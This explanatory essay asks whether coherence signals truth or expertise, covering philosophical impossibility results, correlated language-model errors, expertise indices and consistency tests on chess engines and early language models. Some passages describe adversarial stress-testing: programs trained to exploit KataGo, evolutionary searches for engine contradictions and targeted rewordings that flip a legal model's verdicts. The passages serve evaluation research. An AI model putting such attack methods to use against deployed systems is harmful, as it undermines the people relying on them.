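In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. Merricks (1995) quotes their example in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*. A detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but he has added a belief that could be false, so the probability that all of them are true has fallen.

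Merricks replies that we should ask how probable each belief is, rather than the whole system. Learning about the twin makes Dunnit's guilt more likely. Someone who cared only about keeping a whole system free of falsehoods could do so by believing almost nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that Klein and Warfield's calculation also leaves out relevant evidence, namely that someone reported each claim. Once these reports are included, a larger and more coherent set can be more probable than the smaller one.

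The replies work because the detective has evidence that the twin exists. If the detective had invented the twin, the testimony would fit together just as well, but Dunnit's guilt would be no more likely. Similarly, when a language model explains away a conflict between two of its answers, the explanation makes the answers more likely to be true only if there is evidence for it.

### The impossibility results

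*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) shows that more coherence does not always make truth more likely, even when the witnesses are credible, independent and equally reliable. This holds for any measure of coherence that ranks all sets of claims using only the probabilities of the claims.

Suppose n witnesses each report one claim. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the reported claims are false, and let x be a witness's chance of asserting a falsehood divided by the chance of asserting a truth. Then

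P(all the claims are true | the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

For the two independent witnesses above, x is 1/4, a₀ is 0.1, a₁ is 0 because they report the same claim, and a₂ is 0.9. These values again give 0.64.

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims, here called S and T. The first four columns of numbers are prior probabilities. The last two are the probabilities that all three claims are true, given the witnesses' reports. One is for good witnesses, who are ten times as likely to assert a truth as a falsehood, and the other is for poor ones, who are twice as likely.

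| Set | None false | One false | Two false | All false | Good witnesses | Poor witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Good witnesses rarely assert falsehoods, so the main risk is that one claim is false, which is more likely in S. With poor witnesses, two false reports are also a serious risk, and this is much more likely in T. The set more likely to be true changes when witnesses are exactly five times as likely to assert a truth as a falsehood. Whichever set we call more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

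Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could escape this example by scoring S and T as equally coherent. He proves a separate result for the simplest case, in which two witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or useless. A useless witness asserts the claim at random, with a chance equal to its prior probability h. After both have asserted it, its probability is

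(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

If r, the chance that each witness is reliable, is 0.5, agreement between two witnesses raises the probability of a claim with a prior of 0.1 to 0.93, and that of a claim with a prior of 0.3 to 0.89. The claim with the lower prior ends up more probable because two unreliable witnesses would seldom both assert it by chance. If r is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.45, so the order is reversed. A measure based only on the claims doesn't take r into account, so if it scores the two agreements differently, its ranking will be wrong for some value of r. The only measures that avoid this error give every such agreement the same score, so they can't help anyone judge which claim is more likely to be true.

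Critics question the two theorems' assumptions. Huemer argues that coherence can also depend on who made the reports. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that some sets can't be ranked by coherence. Neither theorem shows that coherence is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. But turning a coherence score into a probability of truth requires knowing how reliable the source is, which is hard to find out for a system that is better than its examiners.

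### One model, asked many times

If a tester asks a model the same question ten times, the ten answers aren't independent, because they all depend on the same training data and the same weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A misconception picked up in training can therefore appear in every answer. Huemer similarly argues that a witness doesn't make an improbable story much more coherent by repeating it, whereas several sources telling the same story would be impressive.

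Developers often sample a model several times and keep the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. More samples give a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make the method more likely to select it, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out.

Lewis's argument assumed that false witnesses would tell many different stories. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) asked a model each question eight times and calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers matched. On difficult science questions with four options, this chance was 0.65 for the smaller of two versions of Qwen3, and 0.77 when the same model wrote out its reasoning before answering. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the chance would have been about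 0.33.

Suppose two independent answers each have a 50% chance of being right. If there are a hundred equally likely wrong answers, agreement raises the chance that they are right to 99%. With three equally likely wrong answers, it is 75%. If wrong answers match 77% of the time, it is only 56%. Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, and voting still helped on average. In Althoubi's main set of mathematics problems, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, whether or not the models reasoned first.

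A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a group of correlated ones is worth. For N votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. A thousand such attempts would be worth only 3.3. The study also tested giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, but this didn't solve the problem.

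Using models from different companies may add little independent evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from other research. Some of the correlation between the models reflects events that nobody could predict, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

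Multiple-choice tests show shared mistakes more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not reduce the overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

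### Contradictions don't require independence

These problems affect only the use of agreement as evidence of truth. When answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, whether or not their sources are independent or credible. Shared training therefore doesn't weaken a contradiction as proof of error.

A tester can also make accidental agreement less likely. When two suspects claim to have had dinner together, detectives question them separately about details they probably didn't rehearse, such as who paid and where they sat. Similarly, a tester can ask a model varied and unexpected questions in separate conversations, so that it can't adjust an answer to fit earlier ones. If the model's errors are unconnected, some of them will probably conflict.

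Agreement among answers doesn't rule out errors with a common source. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right about a topic, a 45% chance of making unconnected errors and a 5% chance of relying on a coherent but mistaken picture. A model making unconnected errors passes each check by luck a quarter of the time, while a correct or coherently mistaken model always passes. After five passes, the chance that the model is right rises to 91%. Further checks of this kind can't raise it beyond 91%, because a coherently mistaken model passes them too. Raising it further requires other evidence, such as how the model does on questions with known answers.

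## Consistency as a sign of expertise in people

Courts, hospitals and schools depend on human experts whose judgments, such as prison sentences and essay grades, can't be checked against an answer key. Anyone able to write the key would already have to be an expert. In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed some conditions that experts should still meet. They should agree with each other about the same case, and each should reach the same judgment on seeing it again.

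These conditions are necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call repeatability a "silver standard", useful when there is no gold standard. In an experiment they describe, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases based on real patients. Five of the cases appeared twice. The two estimates for the same case differed by 10 percentage points or less 62% of the time, by 11 to 20 points 25% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time.

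Repeatability is easy to fake, for example by saying 50% for every patient. An expert should also give different answers to different cases, an ability that psychologists call discrimination.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau combined the two requirements in a single ratio, which they named after themselves and the statistician William Cochran:

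CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, a tester asks a judge to rate n cases r times each, and works out the judge's average rating for each case. Discrimination measures how far these averages lie from the judge's overall average. Inconsistency measures how far the individual ratings lie from the average for their own case. With xᵢⱼ for the j-th rating of case i, x̄ᵢ for the average rating of that case and x̄ for the overall average,

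discrimination = r Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

inconsistency = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² / (n(r − 1))

Suppose three doctors each estimate the risk of heart failure, in percent, for the same three patients on two occasions.

| Doctor | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 25 | 45, 55 | 75, 85 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| B | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
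| C | 75, 85 | 45, 55 | 15, 25 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |

Doctor A's averages are 20, 50 and 80, and the overall average is 50. The squared distances are 900, 0 and 900, which add up to 1,800. Multiplying this sum by the two ratings per patient and dividing by n − 1, which is also two, gives 1,800 again. Each of A's six estimates is 5 points from the average for its patient, so the squared distances add up to 150, and dividing by three gives 50. Doctor B separates the patients less and varies more, and scores 1, which is about what random answers would score over many cases.

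Doctor C scores as well as Doctor A but ranks the patients in the opposite order. If A is right, C would send the healthiest patient to hospital and the sickest one home. Weiss and Shanteau acknowledged this weakness. Good judges score highly, but so does anyone who responds reliably to an irrelevant feature, such as a doctor who estimates heart failure from the patient's height.

Researchers can study how often this matters in practice by using tasks with known answers. In one test, twelve experienced golfers each made 42 putts at targets between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball rolled, without using the position of the target. The golfers' ranking on the index had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by how close their balls stopped to the target. When twenty students added and multiplied numbers in their heads, the correlation between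 the index and accuracy was 0.46. The index therefore reflected some of the differences in skill but missed many others.

In the golf test, agreement predicted accuracy better than the index did. Ranking the golfers by how closely their distances matched the group's average gave a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy. But the golfers were all competent and aiming at the same target, so their average was close to the right distance.

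The index has also given sensible results in simulated air traffic control. Scores fell when people had more planes to handle, and kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped improving. But the researchers first had to choose what to measure, which takes some knowledge of the job. They eventually settled on how long planes took to cross a sector.

In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in various flying scenarios. In their first study, scores did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. This may be because someone who has never flown can still rate thunderstorms as more dangerous than light cloud every time.

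### Coherence and correspondence

In 1996, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for judgments. *Correspondence* is agreement with the facts, or accuracy, and *coherence* is agreement with the rules of logic and probability.

If coherent people were also more accurate, an examiner could use coherence to choose whom to believe. But in several early studies, from 1987 to 1994, George Wright, Peter Ayton and their colleagues found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues list three later studies that found weak links.

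In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reply that Wright's experiments had too few participants to detect a moderate correlation. They also criticise how Wright's team scored coherence. The team measured accuracy with squared errors, so overestimates and underestimates both counted against a participant. But it measured coherence by averaging signed errors, so opposite errors cancelled. Someone whose probabilities added up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next would have received a perfect coherence score.

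The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Mellers and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Weaver and Stewart as an example of a weak link, while Collins and colleagues cite it as evidence that a link exists. A small but real correlation would fit both descriptions, though it would give an examiner little help in choosing between two people.

Mellers and colleagues approached the question from the other end by starting with people known to be accurate. US intelligence agencies had sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people predicted world events, and the organisers named the top 2% each year "superforecasters". The researchers gave reasoning tests to these superforecasters, to less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and to undergraduates. One problem concerned a 40-year-old woman with a 1% chance of having breast cancer. A scan is positive for 80% of women with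 the disease and 9.6% of women without it. If her scan is positive, Bayes' rule puts her chance of having cancer at

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Of the superforecasters, 40% came within a percentage point of this answer, compared with 18% of the other forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters also did best on the other four problems of this kind. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were generally about as far off as the other people who got it wrong.

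The superforecasters also gave narrower probability ranges for words such as "likely", and separated "almost certain" from "almost impossible" more sharply. A combined score for all these skills correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in another. Part of this link may come from training in probability, which the other forecasters had not received. Comparing an elite group with undergraduates also makes any link look stronger than it would among ordinary forecasters. Across all participants, the correlations between coherence, consistency and discrimination were only 0.08 to 0.39.

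### Weighting forecasters by their coherence

Even a weak sign of accuracy can be useful for combining many people's forecasts. The usual method is a simple average, which works well if everyone is coherent and answers every question. Predd, Osherson and two colleagues addressed cases where some experts are incoherent or skip questions in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008). Skipped questions can make the combined forecast incoherent even when each expert is coherent. Suppose one expert gives only a 30% chance that a party wins an election, and another gives only a 40% chance that it wins and then raises taxes. The combined forecast is incoherent because it rates winning and raising taxes as more likely than winning.

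An aggregator, the person combining the forecasts, can do two things about incoherence. One is to correct it by moving each person's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, which the dominance theorem guarantees will improve the squared-error score. The other is to give incoherent people less weight in the average. A common formula is

weight = e^(−βd)

where d is the distance from a person's stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, and β sets how severe the penalty is. If β is 0, everyone counts equally.

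Suppose a judge gives the four teams in a tournament's semi-finals 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% chances of winning the tournament. These add up to 120%, and the nearest coherent forecast is five points lower for each team. The distance is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1, so with β = 5 the judge's weight is 0.61. A judge who says 50% for every team is at a distance of 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.08.

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) used both steps in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* and improved on a simple average by up to 30%. In their experiments, 58 psychology students estimated the probability that each of four related statements was true, for each of 60 topics. For the moon landings, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

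Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to find out how much the weighting contributed. They corrected everyone's probabilities first, then compared weighted averages with unweighted ones. In the best of many combinations of formula, severity and group size, weighting alone reduced the average error by 21.4%. This result came from simulated groups of 100, which the researchers built by drawing repeatedly from about 30 students. Subtracting this figure from the original study's 30% would not give the correction's contribution, because that study used squared errors and the reanalysis used absolute ones.

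The order of the questions made a large difference. In one experiment, 30 students rated one statement on each of the 60 topics before rating a second on any topic. In the other, 28 students rated all four statements about a topic in a row. Weighting helped more when statements about the same topic were far apart.

Collins and colleagues explain this by how people come to give coherent answers. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will say 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for one of the two, without needing to remember any earlier answer. Someone who is guessing can make the three answers add up when the questions are adjacent, but will probably lose track when 60 other topics come in between. Spacing the questions therefore removes much of the coherence that comes from keeping track of earlier answers, but less of the coherence that comes from knowledge.

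Some uninformed people still give coherent answers, such as a student who is certain that Aldrin was first. Others say 50% whenever they have no idea, which researchers call the "fifty–fifty blip". Because these 50% answers pass the negation check, Karvetski and colleagues got better results by dropping it and testing whether the chances given for Armstrong and for Aldrin added up to the chance given for one of the two. Answering 50% to all three fails this test.

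Students' coherence on one topic was also a poor guide to their accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, aggregate accuracy improved slightly with spaced questions and hardly at all with grouped ones. In these experiments, coherence was mainly a sign that a student knew a particular fact.

Weighting produced a larger gain, up to 38.0%, on a statistics puzzle with 2,858 participants. Participants read about two species of turtle on an imaginary island, received some of the probabilities linking species to genes, and estimated the rest. Bayes' rule determines the missing numbers, so anyone whose answers were coherent with the given information was also correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions where a coherent answer can be false. Even on this puzzle, four participants answered 50% to everything and were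 coherent by accident. Strong weighting sometimes gave these four a large share of the average and made the average less accurate.

The largest of these studies, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011), combined nearly half a million real forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than correcting the incoherence alone did.

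An experiment with fifty UK intelligence analysts had the opposite result. The analysts read about a detainee from one of four tribes, and were given the size of each tribe and twelve clues such as language and age. They then estimated the probability of each tribe, and of the detainee being friendly or hostile, which depended on the tribe. Half of them used a structured method that intelligence agencies teach for comparing hypotheses. The probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average with the method and 154% without it. The probabilities for friendly and hostile added up to nearly 100% in both groups, so a test that used only that pair would have detected little inconsistency.

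Correcting the incoherence cut the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging all fifty corrected forecasts reduced the error to 0.09. Weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally. Part of the reason may be that the analysts answered all these questions on one page, where making the answers add up correctly requires only arithmetic.

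Even after the 35% improvement, the typical analyst was less accurate than someone who ignored every clue and gave each tribe 25%. The researchers' correct answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so that person's average error would have been 0.135. Much of the improvement came from shrinking totals that were far too large, and the corrected numbers still contained little information about which tribe was most likely.

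### Asking a model in separate sessions

Some of these consistency tests are easier to run on a language model than on a person. A doctor may recognise a case from an hour earlier and repeat the estimate from memory. A model that starts every conversation afresh has no access to its earlier answers, so separate sessions are a stricter form of the spaced questions that worked best with students. A tester can also repeat each case thousands of times, whereas the doctors saw only five cases twice.

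The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index needs adapting for AI models, however. A developer can set a model to choose its most probable next word every time, so that its answers to an identical question barely vary. Inconsistency then falls towards zero and the index rises without limit, although the model is no more expert than before. For a meaningful score, the tester has to repeat the case in different words or with irrelevant details changed. More repetitions make the score more precise but do not help tell doctor A from doctor C.

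Weighting by coherence carries over less well to AI models, because it depends on differences between people. Some students knew who first walked on the moon and others didn't, and coherence helped identify those who did. Repeated runs of one model don't differ in what they know, and even different models often share their mistakes.

A tester with a single model can compare its coherence across topics, instead of comparing judges, and trust it more on topics where its answers fit together. The student experiments partly support this, since coherence on a topic was a sign of accuracy on that topic. The experiments also suggest that good results on history questions would be a poor reason to trust the same model on medical ones.

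The people who tested these methods on humans could check their results because they knew where the golf target was, who had landed on the moon and which participants were qualified pilots. When a model is better than its testers, they can check the methods only on questions they can answer, and have to assume that the link between consistency and accuracy still holds on harder ones.

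## Contradictions found in superhuman chess engines and early language models

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that plays better than any person. Fluri and colleagues tested whether its evaluations of related positions contradicted each other. They then ran similar tests on the forecasts and legal judgments of early language models.

### Four checks on a chess engine

Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). A neural network makes a first estimate, which the program refines by searching through possible continuations. The researchers let it examine 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play.

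The researchers took four checks from the rules of chess. If a player has only one legal move, playing it adds no new information, so the evaluation should stay the same. Rotating or reflecting the board should also make no difference if neither side can castle and there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. Swapping the two sides' positions should make no difference on any board, as long as the player to move changes too. Finally, playing the engine's recommended move should barely change the evaluation, because the evaluation already assumes that both sides will play their best moves.

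For three of the checks, the researchers used 400,000 positions from master-level games. Boards without pawns are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random. For each one, they recorded the largest change in evaluation across seven rotations and reflections. The table gives the share of positions where the evaluation changed by more than each amount.

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
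|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

A change of 0.5 is large. If draws were impossible, it would be the difference between a 50% and a 75% chance of winning. Such changes were rare, but they still occurred on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09%).

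In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After the move, Leela's estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A person can follow the checkmate on the board and see that the move was a blunder.

### Searching for longer, and searching for failures

Leela contradicted itself less when it searched for longer. With no search beyond the first estimate, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2% of its recommended moves. This fell to 0.2% when it examined 400 positions and 0.03% when it examined 3,200. That last eightfold increase in search made contradictions between 3 and 6.6 times rarer, with the smallest ones declining the least. If that trend continued, making changes above 0.05 ten times rarer would take about 80 times more search.

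Testers can also search for contradictions deliberately instead of generating boards at random. Fluri and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It started with 1,000 random boards and kept those whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. It then swapped pieces between the surviving boards, made small random alterations and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting again with new boards.

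Random sampling and the evolutionary algorithm were each tested on 50,000 boards, with Leela examining 1,600 positions per evaluation. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.75 on 0.01% of the random boards and 0.09% of the evolved ones. Two further runs of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The counts are small, since 0.01% of 50,000 is only five boards. The algorithm found severe contradictions more often than random sampling did, but contradictions overall less often, with changes above 0.05 on about 9% of boards instead of 15%.

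### Whether the contradictions are bugs

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues question whether such contradictions are real faults. They repeated a study in which Méndez and colleagues applied similar checks to Stockfish, another superhuman engine. In that study Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead (five moves by each side). Martin and colleagues interviewed four strong players, who all considered this too shallow for any use.

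Martin and colleagues found the same contradictions under the original conditions. But when they used positions from real games and had Stockfish search twenty half-moves ahead, disagreements of more than about a third of a pawn almost disappeared. Both changes mattered. On the original positions, which included random boards and checkmate puzzles, deeper search alone did not eliminate the contradictions, and those between mirrored boards became more common.

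Martin and colleagues also traced much of the disagreement to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves. The engine skips lines that can't beat one it has already found, so transforming the board, which changes the order, also changes which lines it skips. They altered the code so that the original and transformed boards used matching orders. At a search depth of ten half-moves, this removed 95% of the differences on random boards. At twenty, it removed only about 10% completely, though it reduced about half to less than 0.4 of a pawn. They call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug", since enforcing a matching order would slow the engine without making it play better.

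The two evaluations still can't both be right, because equivalent positions have the same value. But an evaluation after a short search is provisional, and an error in it matters only if it affects the choice of move, so some of Leela's contradictions are probably harmless. Its blunder with the rook was harmful, because the error was in the move itself and the position came from a real game. Leela also searches differently from Stockfish, so the order of moves may not explain its contradictions.

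### Consistency and playing strength

Strength and consistency don't always go together, although more search improved both in Leela. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and an older one that uses rules written by human experts. They adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela. The older version needed to examine about 4.1 million positions to reach this level, compared with 81,000 for the newer one.

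Although the two versions were now equally strong, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after 1.1% of recommended moves in the newer version and 0.2% in the older one. The researchers then limited the older version to 81,000 positions as well, a setting at which it would lose a large majority of games to the newer one. It was still nearly as consistent as the newer version on recommended moves, with a failure rate of 1.2%, and on swapping sides, but it did much worse on rotated boards. Leela's failure rates can't be compared with Stockfish's, because Stockfish reports a certain win more readily, which exaggerates the changes in its evaluations.

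Consistency may be a better guide when systems differ widely in skill. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate chess positions. They ranked the models twice, once by consistency on four kinds of related positions and once by how closely their evaluations matched Stockfish's. The rankings were the same except that the top two models swapped places. However, one of the four consistency scores used Stockfish's evaluations, which made the rankings more likely to agree.

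A fifth check, rotating boards without pawns, gave a different result. Every model failed it. For each model, at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs of evaluations were within three pawns of each other. Models often rejected the rotated boards as illegal, and 818 of these replies included the false claim that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The models had misread the rotated boards, so this check is weak evidence of how well they judge positions they can read.

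### Rare failures and determined opponents

A program can beat every human without evaluating every position correctly, because it only has to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponents. In games simple enough for a computer to solve completely, researchers can count the mistakes. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained a Connect Four program by having it play against itself, as Leela did to learn chess. It played strongly, but only 78.5% of its moves matched those of a perfect solver, and it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games. On positions reached by random moves, only 58.9% of its moves matched the solver's.

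Opponents who look for such mistakes can exploit them far more often than ordinary play suggests. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. The most successful program lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones, and still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

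KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, which protected it against the original attack. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) trained new opponents against the improved versions. One won 91% of its games using a different trick, but fewer when KataGo searched for longer. Another used a new form of the ring attack and won 56% of games against a later version that examined about 65,000 positions per move.

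These attacks were designed to win games, not to find contradictions. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, came closer to a consistency check. They looked for places to add one or two stones that should make no difference to the game. In 58% of the games they tested, they could find two such stones that made KataGo, limited to a short search, choose a losing move. Amateur players who reviewed a sample agreed that 90% of the moves were obviously bad. In one case KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of capturing a much larger group. Lan and colleagues relied on an engine with a longer search to confirm that the added stones were irrelevant. Fluri and colleagues needed only the rules of chess, so their method still works when no stronger engine is available.

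A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore a poor guide to how a system will do when someone tries to make it fail. The researchers measured Leela's failure rate on boards they sampled, but their genetic algorithm found severe failures many times more often.

### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasting questions. The table gives the share of strong violations (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) when the models were set to vary their answers as little as possible.

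| Check | Size of test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 175 pairs | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases | 104 questions, four wordings each | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 50 questions, five years each | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four questions | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 on the first three checks, but it still predicted sports records that got worse over time. These contradictions were not minor. The inconsistency score for such quantities depends on how closely the order of the forecasts matches the order of the years, and swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years out of five gives a score of only 0.05.

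GPT-4 improved little on the Bayes' rule check. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep finding failures as models improve. But the high rate of strong violations is partly due to how they scored this check. They took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong. If a model gives 50% for three of the four probabilities and 60% for the fourth, the two sides are 0.25 and 0.30, and the score is 0.22, a strong violation. For an event and its negation, the same ten-point error would score only 0.1.

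Random variation between runs explains only a small part of the contradictions. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times in identical words, about 6% of the tests showed strong violations, compared with about 30% when they used four different wordings. Some contradictions arose because GPT-3.5 overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated question but then gave the probability of the original event. These are real errors, but they do not necessarily show that the model is bad at judging future events.

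The researchers also tried telling the models to work out the opposite of each question and consider both before answering. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase represents only five more failures and may be due to chance, but the instruction didn't make GPT-4 more consistent overall. Telling the models to restate each question in a standard form before answering brought no clear improvement, even on paraphrases.

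### Human rights cases and bail

For the first legal test, Fluri and colleagues used a small language model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its predictions matched the recorded outcome in about 82% of cases. They reworded one fact at a time in 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, and only when the model had rated the two outcomes about equally likely.

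The researchers then looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and reworded that fact. The rewording reversed half of the predictions of no violation and 7% of the predictions of a violation. As in chess, a targeted search found failures that random sampling had mostly missed. A tester who can't see inside a model would have to find the important facts some other way.

In the second test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should be released on bail. For each suspect, they created ten variants with a more or less serious criminal record, leaving details such as age and sex unchanged. For 78 suspects, or 5%, at least one answer moved in the wrong direction, toward release when the record was more serious or toward detention when it was less serious.

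Most of these cases involved a change to or from "undecided". Only ten were outright reversals. In seven, GPT-3.5 granted bail to the original suspect but refused it to one with a less serious record. In the other three, it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to one with a more serious record. When the researchers allowed more random variation in the answers, they found 21 inconsistent cases, two of them outright reversals.

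Fluri and colleagues think the failure rate was low because each description contained only a few facts, which made a simple rule easy to apply. But a rule that refused bail to every man and granted it to every woman would pass all these checks, because none of them changed the suspect's sex.

### Whether contradictory forecasts deserve trust

Fluri and colleagues conclude that contradictions as simple as the ones about sports records make any forecast by these models "inherently untrustworthy". By the same reasoning, people should ignore Leela, although its chess advice is far better than any human's. A proven error somewhere in a system's answers is no reason to reject all of them, especially if the alternative is a person who also makes mistakes.

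The argument is stronger for the language models than for Leela. Leela's contradictions were mostly small, and it has a long record of winning games. The language models contradicted themselves far more often, and nobody could yet check their forecasts for 2035. For about one pair in nine, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%, so at least one of them was wrong by more than 10 points. That is a good reason not to base an important decision on a single GPT-4 forecast. Its forecasts could still have been useful on average, but the experiment did not measure their accuracy.

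## Do more coherent forecasters forecast better?

In people, coherence is at best a modest guide to accuracy. Language models are easier to compare because a tester can ask every model thousands of questions about past events, score the answers for consistency without using the outcomes, and then score them for accuracy against the outcomes. In three such comparisons, the models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better. Why they did matters for using coherence as a guide when no outcomes exist.

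### Ten checks on questions with known outcomes

Paleka and colleagues published the earliest of the three comparisons in December 2024. They tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the early reasoning model o1-preview. Several models gave probabilities both immediately and after writing out their reasoning. With two versions of GPT-4o, this made 15 forecasters.

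The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and created another 1,000 from news articles published in July and August 2024. News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions based on them usually have the answer "yes". To balance this, the researchers had GPT-4o write variants with a different company or place, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. A language model with internet access looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests. All the events took place after the forecasters' training data ended.

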